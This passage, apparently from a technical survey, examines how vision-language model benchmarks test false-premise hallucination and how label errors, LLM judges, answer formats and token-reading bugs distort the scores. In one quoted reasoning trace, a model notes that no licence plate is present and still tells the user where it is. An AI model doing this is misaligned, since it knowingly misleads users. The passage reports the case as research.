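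| Object | Question | Correct reply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper (present) | "Is the newspaper in the image?" | Yes | 97.4% |
| Magazine (look-alike, absent) | "Is the magazine in the image?" | No | 77.8% |
| Television (ordinary, absent) | "Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no television | 72.8% |
| Magazine (look-alike, absent) | "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no magazine | 43.5% |

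The published averages cover ten models, but they count five of them twice, once with written reasoning and once without. For the ten models without reasoning, the averages are 97.2%, 76.0%, 71.9% and 45.2%. The individual results without reasoning are:

| Model | Direct, present | Direct, look-alike | Presupposing, ordinary absent | Presupposing, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8% | 79.8% | 93.8% | 74.8% |
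| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.7% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.4% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 93.8% | 82.2% | 86.0% | 51.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 98.1% | 76.4% | 86.4% | 46.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 97.7% | 79.5% | 76.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8% | 67.1% | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.0% | 75.6% | 44.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 96.5% | 62.8% | 19.4% | 1.9% |

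All ten models did worst when the question presupposed a look-alike, but the results in the table suggest different weaknesses. Qwen3.5-Plus rejected 93.8% of the premises about ordinary absent objects. Its accuracy on look-alikes was only five points lower when the question presupposed them than when it asked about them directly, so it seems to struggle mostly with telling similar objects apart. Gemma-3-4B accepted four out of five premises about ordinary absent objects and rejected only five of 258 about look-alikes. Better recognition of magazines would probably not help it much, because it rarely rejects any premise.

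Five of the eight question templates also name the visible object, as in "Is the magazine to the left or to the right of the newspaper?", which makes it harder to read "the magazine" as a loose name for the newspaper. All eight offer two answers, neither of which is correct when the object is absent. The direct questions say "the magazine" where POPE would say "a magazine", and Loftus and Zanni found that changing "a" to "the" was enough to make people more likely to report seeing an object. If this change affects VLMs in the same way, the direct questions were already slightly suggestive, and the comparison understates the effect of presupposing an object.

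Because the benchmark has no direct questions about ordinary absent objects, such as "Is the television in the image?", we can't tell how much of the 28% error rate on the television question comes from presupposing the object. We also can't tell whether a look-alike makes a presupposition more misleading or only adds errors of its own. *ORIC* offers a rough substitute for one model, since Qwen3-VL-8B correctly denied 97.2% of the randomly chosen absent objects there, also in photographs from MSCOCO:

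| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct question | Presupposing question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary absent object | 97.2% (from *ORIC*) | 81.4% | 15.8 points |
| Look-alike absent object | 80.6% | 58.1% | 22.5 points |

If the borrowed figure is about right, presupposing an object raised the model's error rate by more percentage points for look-alikes (from 19% to 42%) than for ordinary objects (from 3% to 19%). In relative terms, however, the increase was larger for ordinary objects, where errors rose more than sixfold, while errors on look-alikes roughly doubled. The borrowed figure is uncertain because the two benchmarks chose their objects differently. The ordinary objects in PVFH-Bench come from only 36 categories, and the prompt that produced them didn't specify whether they should fit the scene, so some may be unrelated to the scene and others may be expected in it.

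### The effect of written reasoning

Wang and colleagues retested five of the models in a version or mode that writes out its reasoning before answering. On the hardest questions, those that presuppose a look-alike, average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 40.2%, even though reasoning gives the model a chance to detect that the object isn't there. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

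| Model | Direct, look-alike | Presupposing, ordinary absent | Presupposing, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8% → 78.3% | 93.8% → 63.2% | 74.8% → 36.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 82.6% → 82.9% | 82.9% → 77.1% | 68.6% → 52.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 79.5% → 77.9% | 76.7% → 62.4% | 45.0% → 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% → 82.9% | 88.4% → 82.2% | 58.1% → 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% → 84.1% | 81.4% → 87.2% | 58.1% → 40.3% |

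Reasoning raised the average on direct questions about look-alikes only slightly, from 79.3% to 81.2%, so it didn't make the models worse at recognising objects in general. The harm was mostly confined to questions with a false premise, though Qwen3-VL-8B improved when that premise was about an ordinary object. The comparison is less direct for the two Qwen3-VL models than for the others, because their reasoning versions were trained separately. The Seed models have an adjustable amount of reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy between the lowest setting and the highest.

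The models' written reasoning suggests how the errors arise. When asked whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of the image, Qwen3.5-Plus first described the paper on a person's lap as a newspaper or a large magazine. It then called it "the magazine/newspaper", located it, and answered that the magazine was in the lower half. Its reasoning never settled whether the object was a magazine. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify errors of this type. The most common explanation was that the tested model had treated the visible object as evidence for the absent one, and a less common one was that it had simply assumed the absent object existed. These labels describe what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

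More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the hardest questions were on images where the same model had answered the direct question correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the errors don't come from visual confusion alone. They are right, but a share that high follows from the average accuracies alone. With reasoning, the models got 59.8% of the hardest questions wrong and 18.8% of the direct questions about look-alikes. As with the reversals in HalluScope, the difference is a minimum, so at least 59.8 − 18.8 = 41.0 points of the errors on the hardest questions, or 69% of them, must be on images with a correct direct answer. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the share would be about 81%, and "over two thirds" is too imprecise to rule that out.

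Wang and colleagues tested whether the models kept returning to the look-alike by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each step of a model's computation draws on each part of the input. For 50 images, each with both questions about the look-alike, they located the patches that show the visible object, such as the newspaper. They then measured the average share of attention that went to those patches from each word of the reasoning and the answer.

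| Attention to the visible object, per word | Direct question | Presupposing question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, mean | 0.0104 | 0.0097 |
| Answer, mean | 0.0059 | 0.0069 |
| Answer, median | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| Answer, standard deviation | 0.0090 | 0.0114 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that attention during the answer was about 17% higher with the presupposing question. However, the median hardly changed, so a few images probably account for most of the increase. If we treat the two sets of 50 as independent, the difference in means has a standard error of about 0.002, twice the difference. Pairing the images would reduce this error, but we would need the individual differences to know by how much. Even with more images, the measurement would be ambiguous, because a model has to look at the newspaper both to mistake it for a magazine and to find out that it isn't one. Comparing correct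 and incorrect answers to the same question would be more informative. So would asking where the newspaper is, which would show how much attention a question about position attracts when its premise is true.

### How testers check that an object is absent

All these scores are valid only if the absent objects really are absent. POPE and ORIC rely on the MSCOCO labels. Labellers were supposed to mark every instance of 80 categories, so a category without a mark counts as absent. This method needs no new labelling, but it restricts the questions to those 80 categories, and a category that the labellers missed is wrongly counted as absent.

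Khayatan and colleagues wanted more categories, so they checked each candidate object with software. They searched the image for the object using Grounding DINO, an earlier version of the detector in *ORIC*. They treated the object as absent if the detector found no matching region, and as present if it found one with a confidence above 0.6. For matches with lower confidence, they showed Qwen2-VL-7B the region and a description of the whole image, and asked whether the object was there. An umbrella passed on the detector's confidence alone, at 0.61. The VLM confirmed a flag that had scored only 0.41 and rejected a "handbag" that had scored 0.598 but was really a shopping bag.

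If a detector misses an object that is in the image, the tester adds a question with a wrong answer, whereas a false detection only makes the tester discard a usable question. Testers therefore have reason to discard an object at the slightest sign of a match. But the absent objects that a detector wrongly reports may be the same ones that a VLM hallucinates, so a cautious filter can make the test too easy. *DASH* (2025), which searches web images for objects that VLMs systematically hallucinate, names its conservative detector threshold as a possible limitation for the most advanced models.

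Using a VLM for the check raises another problem if the same VLM is later tested. Whenever Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly confirmed an object in the uncertain range, Khayatan and colleagues removed that object from the list of absent ones, and with it a question that Qwen2-VL-7B would probably have answered wrongly. Qwen2-VL-7B later scored highest of the five models on direct questions about expected objects. Its advantage from the check may be small, because the check used a cropped region and the test uses the whole image. Khayatan and colleagues mention that several VLMs could check the objects together, which would reduce the advantage of any one of them.

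PVFH-Bench carries the same risk, since Qwen3.5-Plus chose the pairs of objects and also came first overall. Any advantage from choosing them should be clearest on direct questions about the look-alikes, but there it came only fourth of the ten models. It had been required to name look-alikes that were absent, yet when asked about them directly, it failed to deny 52 of the 258. In each case, either the label is wrong or the model contradicted its own correct answer.

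A human audit suggests that the labels are mostly right. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 questions, 50 of each type, and had one person inspect the images. After repeats were removed, the annotator confirmed 113 of 114 absent-object labels and 41 of 43 present-object labels. With one error in 114, the true error rate for absent-object labels could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5%. Even 5% is small compared with a drop of almost 30 points. But the 114 labels mix look-alikes with ordinary absent objects, and the look-alikes are the difficult ones to judge. We also can't tell how often a second annotator would have disagreed with the first.

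### How wrong labels distort the scores

Suppose a share e of the "absent" objects are actually in the image. Let h be the share of truly absent objects that the model accepts, and d the share of the overlooked objects that it correctly notices. Its measured error rate is

measured error = (1 − e) × h + e × d

If 2% of the objects labeled absent are actually present and the model detects 90% of them, label errors raise the measured error rate only from 50% to 50.8%. But they raise a 1% error rate to 2.8%, and nearly two thirds of the apparent hallucinations are correct observations. Label errors therefore matter most for the best models, and of two models with the same true error rate, the one that detects more of the mislabeled objects gets the worse score.

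*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measured how common labeling errors are in POPE. Two people re-examined all 500 images and agreed on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each object.

| POPE's label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The original labellers had overlooked objects such as people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. Many of their wrong "present" labels came from mistaking one object for a similar-looking one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, or a kite carried over someone's shoulder for an umbrella.

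Label errors are also more common for adversarial absent objects than for random ones, because adversarial objects often appear in such scenes and some are present but unlabelled. A model that made no mistakes and said yes to every ambiguous case would be marked wrong on 9.5% of POPE's questions about adversarial absent objects, but on only 1.6% of those about random ones. It would seem to rely on expectations even though it had reported only what was visible. This eight-point gap can't explain the drops of 30 points or more that some models show on expected objects, but it could account for much of a ten-point drop on a test with similar labels. ORIC also takes its labels from MSCOCO, but Li, Ling and colleagues judged just three of the 150 absent-object questions they checked to be faulty, so label errors are unlikely to explain most of the 12 to 16 points that the VLMs lost on that test.

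After correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous questions, Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 models again. Here are five of them, averaged over POPE's three settings:

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
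| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The rankings changed this much partly because the models were so close, with the top twelve on POPE within a point and a half of each other. The corrections also favoured models that answer yes less often. With so many wrong or doubtful "present" labels gone, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes fell from 50% to about 43%. InternVL2.5-78B, which answers yes 43.7% of the time, had been marked wrong for not reporting some objects that were in fact absent. Models that answer yes more readily had gained credit when they agreed with the labellers' mistakes. In the random setting, the number of absent objects that most models wrongly reported almost doubled (from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B), because objects such as scooters and parsley had been relabelled from present to absent.

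If a tester takes true-premise controls from labels like these, about one in eleven will presuppose an object that isn't there. A model that correctly rejects such a premise will appear to over-reject. So the controls need to be checked at least as carefully as the false premises.

For questions about absent objects, the 1.7% error rate that Neuhaus and Hein found in "absent" labels across POPE's three settings is more relevant than the higher rates of missed objects reported in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). That paper relabelled 5,000 MSCOCO images and found 51,487 objects where the original labels had 36,781. In a sample of 600 images, experts estimated that the original labels missed 13.1% of all visible objects and the new labels 6.1%. These figures count individual objects, most of them small, partly hidden or tightly packed. Overlooking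 one person in a crowd doesn't make "person" an absent category if someone else in the crowd is labelled.

### Categories with fuzzy borders

Sometimes a closer look at the picture can't settle whether an object is absent. MSCOCO's labellers, for example, sometimes included teddy bears in the category "bear" and sometimes did not. Neuhaus and Hein found the same inconsistency over whether an airport vehicle is a car and whether a motorcycle is a motorised bicycle. They marked these cases as ambiguous and removed them. If a photograph shows only a teddy bear, "What colour is the bear?" may not have a false premise.

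Removing every doubtful case works for unrelated objects but is a poor solution for look-alikes. The closer an absent object comes to belonging to the visible object's category, the better it tests whether a model confuses the two, but the less certain its absence becomes. Wang and colleagues tried to handle this by instructing Qwen3.5-Plus that the visible object must clearly belong to one category and not the other. That requirement is difficult to meet for some of their own example pairs. Crows and ravens are different birds, but a photograph may not show enough to tell them apart, and most users wouldn't mind which word the model used.

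Penquitt and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a *soft label*. At least eleven people classify each object, and the label records the share who gave each answer. If eight of eleven call something a handbag and three call it a shopping bag, the label gives "handbag" a probability of about 0.73. A tester could use such labels to set a rule for absence, for example that no more than one person in eleven would apply the word to anything in the picture. The tester could then report accuracy separately for objects close to that limit. If a model's errors were concentrated among these objects, they would be weak evidence of suggestibility.

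Human annotators are also open to suggestion. In Penquitt and colleagues' procedure, annotators saw a proposed category for each object and tended to accept it when they were unsure. The effect was clear for MSCOCO's kitchen objects and for Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, but weak or absent for KITTI, a collection of street scenes. A statistical correction removed up to about half of the effect. If researchers check absence by asking people "Is this a magazine?", some will probably agree for the same reason. It is safer to have people name the object before they see the word used in the question.

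## Scoring the replies

Even when an object is certainly absent, a tester has to interpret each reply. A "no" to "Is the magazine in the image?" is easy to score, but "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" can draw more varied replies. A model may clearly reject or accept the premise, hedge, refuse to answer, or give a *hybrid* reply, which denies that there is a magazine but still gives a position, often that of something else.

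Testers usually leave the scoring to an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels another model's free-form replies according to written rules. The table shows how three sets of rules, applied literally, label replies about the magazine. Wang and colleagues wrote the first set for PVFH-Bench. Khayatan and colleagues used the other two, one for HalluScope and one for CP-Bench.

| Reply | PVFH-Bench | HalluScope | CP-Bench |
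|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no magazine." | Rejection | Rejection | Rejection |
| "The magazine is in the lower half." | Acceptance | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| "Lower half." | Acceptance | Rejection | Acceptance |
| "I'm not sure, but probably the lower half." | Acceptance | Rejection | Acceptance |
| "I can't tell." | Rejection | Rejection | Rejection |
| "There is no magazine, but the newspaper is in the lower half." | Rejection, though judges differ | Rejection | Rejection |

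The bare answer "Lower half" gets opposite scores because of what the judge is given. For HalluScope, Khayatan and colleagues give it the reply and the name of the absent object, but not the question, and tell it to treat any object the reply doesn't mention as absent. A model that answers the question about the cap's logo with "Nike" could therefore get credit for rejecting the cap. This would favour models that give short answers and would inflate the published rejection rates. In that case, the lower limits calculated earlier for reversals would be too low, and the models would have reversed themselves even more often.

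All three sets of rules give credit for a refusal, which is generous because "I can't tell which half it's in" still presupposes that the magazine is in the picture. Under the CP-Bench rules, the same kind of reply about an object that is in the picture counts as over-rejection. Counting refusals separately would be more informative.

Hedges are easier to classify. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models with physics questions about videos, instructs its judge to count a reply as an answer if it expresses doubt but still picks one, and to count "neither" as declining to answer a two-way question. The second rule works for most questions, but "neither" can also be correct, as when the question asks which half of the picture a magazine is in and the magazine lies across the middle.

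### Hybrid replies and the second judge

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-Flash as their judge, which might have favoured the Qwen models they were testing. To check, they had GPT-5.4-mini re-grade all the replies from the ten models without written reasoning. Nine of the ten overall scores moved by less than three points, while Seed-2.0-Lite's fell by 4.55 points, from 82.85% to 78.29%. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place.

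That drop amounts to 47 of the model's 1,032 replies, and 37 of them were to the questions that presuppose a look-alike. On those questions alone, five of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Graded by Qwen3.5-Flash | Graded by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.1% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.1% | 57.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 45.0% | 39.9% |

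Seed-2.0-Lite fell from second place to fourth. When Wang and colleagues read the replies on which the judges disagreed, they found that the model often rejected or corrected the object in the question, but then gave the position of a visible substitute or said where the absent object would be. GPT-5.4-mini judged these replies more strictly.

The two types of hybrid should be scored differently. "There is no magazine, but the newspaper is in the lower half" is true and probably more useful than a plain denial, whereas "There is no magazine, but it would be in the lower half" invents a position for something that doesn't exist. A judge that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" has to give them the same score. It would be better to record both whether each reply says that the object is absent and whether it attributes a property to that object.

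The main result of PVFH-Bench holds with either judge. On presupposing questions, the ten models' accuracy was 26.7 points lower for look-alikes than for ordinary absent objects when the first judge scored the replies, and 28.0 points lower when the second did.

Wang and colleagues also had a person grade 200 replies without seeing the judge's labels. The person agreed with Qwen3.5-Flash on 96% of replies about present objects, 98% of replies to direct questions about look-alikes, 96% of replies to presupposing questions about ordinary absent objects, and 92% of replies to presupposing questions about look-alikes. Agreement was lowest on this last group, which matters most. The person and the judge disagreed on four of its 50 replies, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from 2% to 19%. An average over models can also hide a problem with one of them. On presupposing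 questions about look-alikes, the two LLM judges must have disagreed about at least 14% of Seed-2.0-Lite's replies.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of how VLMs handle false premises over several turns of conversation, has a larger check of this kind. Two people and two LLM judges labelled 360 replies from 20 models. A reply counted as a correction if it identified the false premise or clearly repaired it. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that we would expect by chance:

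κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.859 between the two people and ranged from 0.832 to 0.855 between a person and an LLM judge, so the judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.960 between the two judges, so language models seem to have common ways of interpreting replies that people don't always share. A second LLM judge can reveal that some replies are hard to score, as it did for Seed-2.0-Lite, but agreement between two judges is weak evidence that both are right.

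### Answer-format pressure

If an image contains no magazine, a model can correctly answer "no" to "Is there a magazine?", but both options in "Is it in the upper half or the lower half?" are wrong. The model may still pick one because it treats the question as an instruction to choose between them, even if it has detected that the object is missing.

In one example, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-Plus, in its reasoning mode, whether the licence plate was to the left or to the right of the street sign in a picture that contained no licence plate. The model wrote in its reasoning, "I'm confident there is no license plate. But I have to answer the question." It then considered which object the user might have mistaken for a plate. The answer would be "right" for the "For Rent" sign and "left" for the "Chapman Court" sign. Its final reply said that the licence plate was to the right of the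 street sign and didn't mention that there wasn't one. If the written reasoning is a fair record of how the model reached its answer, the model perceived the picture correctly, and the error came from treating a choice between left and right as required.

The format of a question can change how often a model declines to answer it. *VisionTrap* (2025) asked models unanswerable questions about images, with and without a list of options. GPT-4o declined to answer 89% of the questions in one category without the options, compared with 57% with them. LLaVA went from answering every question to answering none. Such an abrupt change can hardly come from a better understanding of the images, and declining every question does not show that a model can tell which ones are answerable.

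*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found almost no effect of format. It compared its multiple-choice results with results on 600 open-ended questions about the positions of objects, and performance closely matched. However, its multiple-choice questions included "Cannot determine" as an answer, so format may matter only when the options leave out such an answer. Models also differ in how often they choose it. When *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added "Unknown" to the "yes" and "no" options of POPE, some models rarely chose it, while others chose it often once the image was badly degraded.

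A two-way question about an absent object has a false premise and no correct option. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) sorts unanswerable multiple-choice questions into types, including those that don't fit the image and those whose options omit the correct answer. "Is the magazine in the upper half or the lower half?" belongs to both types. A tester can isolate the effect of the missing option by asking about an object that is present. If the newspaper is white, "Is the newspaper red or green?" has a true premise but no correct option. A model that picks a colour here will probably also pick a half for the magazine, whether or not it detects that the magazine is absent.

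The opposite control keeps the format and drops the presupposition: "If there is a magazine, is it in the upper half or the lower half?" "If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK" still presupposes a cat, but here the if-clause itself leaves open whether there is a magazine, so the speaker takes nothing for granted. Adding a way out to each version gives four questions:

| | Two answers only | With a way out |
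|---|---|---|
| Presupposes the magazine | "Is the magazine in the upper half or the lower half?" | The same, followed by "You may also answer 'does not apply'." |
| Does not presuppose it | "If there is a magazine, is it in the upper half or the lower half?" | The same, followed by "You may also answer 'does not apply'." |

The difference between the rows is the effect of presupposing the magazine, and the difference between the columns is the effect of the format. PVFH-Bench compares the top left question with "Is the magazine in the image?", which does not presuppose the magazine and has a correct answer, so its results combine the two effects. The conditional question needs a different scoring rule because answering "the lower half" to an "if" question does not claim that there is a magazine. The tester should count how often the model picks a half, not how often it says something false.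 If the model picks a half as often with the "if" as without it, the presupposition adds nothing to the effect of the format.

A lack of options can't fully explain the errors in these tests. HalluScope's presupposing questions are open-ended, so a model can reply, for example, that there is no baseball cap without breaking any instruction. The models still accepted many of the false premises.

### Reading "yes" and "no" from the output

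A program can score "yes" and "no" answers to direct questions without a judge, but Jayakumar and Thilak found in their October 2026 audit that the program can misread these answers. A language model produces text in units called tokens, and its vocabulary can contain several tokens for one word, such as "yes" and "Yes", each with or without a space in front. Some evaluation code compares the model's scores for one "yes" token and one "no" token instead of reading the finished text.

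Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5 on all 9,000 of POPE's MSCOCO questions. The model always answered "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter and a leading space. They then scored the same outputs in two ways, one using all eight forms of the two words and the other using only the lower-case forms without a space. In the adversarial setting, the second method scored 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes".

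This lowered the F1 score from 82.2% to 76.1%. F1 understates the damage, because the misreading also turned some of the model's wrong denials of present objects into correct answers. Their counts show a much larger effect on absent objects. The table gives the share of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 seems to report as present:

| POPE setting | Eight forms | Two forms |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9% | 32.7% |
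| Popular | 7.5% | 45.3% |
| Adversarial | 12.1% | 56.1% |

The misreading also exaggerates the effect of expectation. The gap between random and adversarial objects grows from 9 to 23 points, although the model's answers are the same.

They then tried four ways of reading the answers on four other models. Using LLaVA-1.5's token IDs gave an F1 of zero for two models whose vocabularies differ from LLaVA-1.5's. Searching the generated text for the first "yes" or "no" worked well for three of the models, but it gave InstructBLIP the score of a model that always says yes, because InstructBLIP's text didn't begin with the answer. Only looking up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary worked for all the models.

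We don't know how many published results contain such an error. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report better POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5 after a correction to the model. In five of them, the improvement in the adversarial setting was smaller than the 6.1 points that the reading method alone can produce, and none of the six describes its reading method. The audit doesn't show that any of these improvements is false. A paper might still have found a real gain if it used the same faulty method before and after correcting the model, and the audit used a compressed version of LLaVA-1.5.

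In another check, they found that the answers themselves changed with the prompt template, the standard text around the question. They gave LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 500 adversarial questions in two templates and read the answers correctly both times. The model denied 82% of the absent objects with the first template and 96% with the second, which would look like a large improvement in a test with only absent objects. But it also denied more of the objects that were present, up from 9% to 21%, and F1 was nearly the same, at 87.2% and 86.2%.

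### Sensitivity and criterion

Rejections of absent objects therefore prove little until we know how often the model also rejects objects that are there. *Signal detection theory* combines the two rates. Let H be the share of questions about absent objects in which the model rejects the object, and F the share of questions about present objects in which it does so. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

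The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.95) is 1.64, because 95% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.64.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes, for language models, the decision model behind these formulas. Each image gives the observer some evidence that the object is absent. The amount varies between images, but is higher on average when the object is absent than when it is present. The observer rejects the object when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The *sensitivity* d' is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and the *criterion* c is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. The criterion is positive when the observer is reluctant to reject and negative when it rejects readily. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with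 the same spread whether the object is present or absent.

Suppose model A rejects 80% of absent objects and 5% of present ones, while model B rejects 95% and 20%.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.49 | +0.40 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.64 | −0.84 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

Models A and B distinguish absent from present objects equally well, but B is more likely to answer that an object is missing, so it makes a quarter of A's errors on absent objects. However, when 13% of questions have false premises, as in the earlier sample of chatbot conversations, A handles the premise correctly in 93% of cases and B in 82%.

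A model that rejects everything has H = F = 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to replace each rate k/n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) does in a test of whether two photographs show the same animal. When there are equal numbers of present and absent objects, this correctly gives d' = 0.

The rejection rates from CP-Bench look different when we convert them in this way:

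| Model | Rejects false premises (H) | Rejects true premises (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3% | 2% | 0.17 | +1.97 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13% | 3% | 0.75 | +1.50 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29% | 34% | −0.14 | +0.48 |
| GPT-4V | 61% | 9% | 1.62 | +0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 19% | 2.10 | −0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 19% | 2.16 | −0.20 |

GPT-4o's rejection rate for false premises was 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4V's. Part of this gain came from greater sensitivity and part from a lower threshold for rejecting a premise. With GPT-4V's threshold, GPT-4o would have rejected about 70% of the false premises.

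Models can differ in their criterion far more than people do. In a test of whether portraits were real or AI-generated, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found criteria from −1.10 to +1.45 for VLMs, and close to zero for people from their twenties to their sixties. A model's criterion also depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of judgements by language models, found that attempts to shift the models toward one answer mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged.

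A question that presupposes an absent object could make absent objects harder for the model to distinguish from present ones, which would lower d', or make the model more reluctant to contradict the question, which would raise c. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL rejected 81.5% of HalluScope's expected but absent objects and 6.0% of the present ones, which gives a d' of 2.45. When the questions presupposed the absent objects, it rejected 64.8% of them. If it would still reject 6% of present objects when a question presupposes them, d' has fallen to 1.93. If it would reject only 2%, d' is essentially unchanged and the presupposition has only raised c. Deciding between the two would require a true-premise control, in which questions presuppose objects that are present, and HalluScope doesn't include one.

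The two measures also become unreliable when one of the rates is close to 0% or 100%. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models had hit rates near 100%, so the differences in d' came entirely from their false alarms and did not separately measure sensitivity. The same would happen if a test were so easy that strong models rejected every false premise.

### Cautious prompts in HumbleBench

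If the criterion depends on the prompt, a tester can raise the number of rejections just by asking for caution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether such prompts also improve detection. Their benchmark, HumbleBench, has 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The fifth option is always "None of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of the questions. In one example, the image shows a loaf of bread on a table, and Qwen2.5-VL answers that there is one sandwich.

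Every question includes the option "None of the above", but the 27 models tested seldom chose it. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it for only 52% of the questions where it was correct. Moving the option to other positions in the list made little difference on average. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness because the option is correct for so few questions. A model that never chose it could still score up to 85%.

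The rate at which models correctly chose the option can also be misleading. Cambrian chose it for 65% of the questions where it was correct, and Qwen2.5-VL for only 32%. But Cambrian also chose it for 29% of the questions that had another correct answer, compared with 3% for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL was therefore better at telling the two kinds of question apart, with a d' of 1.39 compared with Cambrian's 0.96.

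Tong and colleagues then told 20 open models to be highly cautious and to prefer "None of the above" to any answer without clear visual evidence. The averages changed as follows:

| | Normal prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "None of the above" when correct | 25.7% | 37.4% |
| Chose it when another option was correct | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Correct on the other questions | 71.3% | 64.6% |
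| Balanced accuracy in detecting when it was correct | 60.3% | 63.1% |
| d' | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| c | 1.27 | 0.86 |

The models used the option more, but became no better at recognising when it was correct. Sensitivity fell by more than 0.1 for ten models and rose by that much for only two. Two models lost far more than the rest, but the median change was also a loss of about 0.1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates of correct decisions, still rose. For a given sensitivity, it is highest when c is zero. The models started with a strong bias against the option, and the prompt moved them closer to zero. A tester who looked only at balanced accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the prompt improved detection.

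Tong and colleagues also gave 300 questions to five people, and conclude that people reject unsupported options considerably more reliably than any of the models. On the unmodified questions, people correctly chose "None of the above" 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on the same questions. But people also chose it wrongly more often, 7.6% of the time against 3.3%. These rates give a d' of about 1.9 for both, which suggests that people were more willing than the best model to choose "None of the above", but no better at telling when it was correct. However, the 67.5% comes from only 40 answers, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in either direction.

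## Asking the same question without the image

Rejection rates show how often a model points out that an object is missing, but not where its answer comes from when it invents one. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a kitchen with no chair and answers that the chair is brown. In the *blank-image control*, a tester asks "What colour is the chair?" again with a plain black image in place of the photograph. If the model still answers "brown", it didn't need the photograph to produce that answer.

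The black image contains no chair either, so the correct reply is the same both times. The two replies together are more informative than either alone:

| With the kitchen | With a black image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Brown" | "Brown" | The question alone was enough to produce the answer |
| "Brown" | "There is no chair" | Something in the photograph, such as the stool, helped the model accept the chair, or the model treats black images as a special case |
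| "There is no chair" | "Brown" | The model used the photograph to reject the premise |
| "There is no chair" | "There is no chair" | The model checked both images, or it rejects most premises |

A single match is weak evidence, because brown is a common colour for chairs. The model may have taken the colour from the stool the first time and guessed it the second time. A better test is to ask about the chair in many photographs that lack one. If the model answers "brown" for nearly all of them and for the blank, the photographs have little influence on its answer. The blanks should come in several colours, since a model that answers "black" may be describing a black image.

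### Four ways to take the image away

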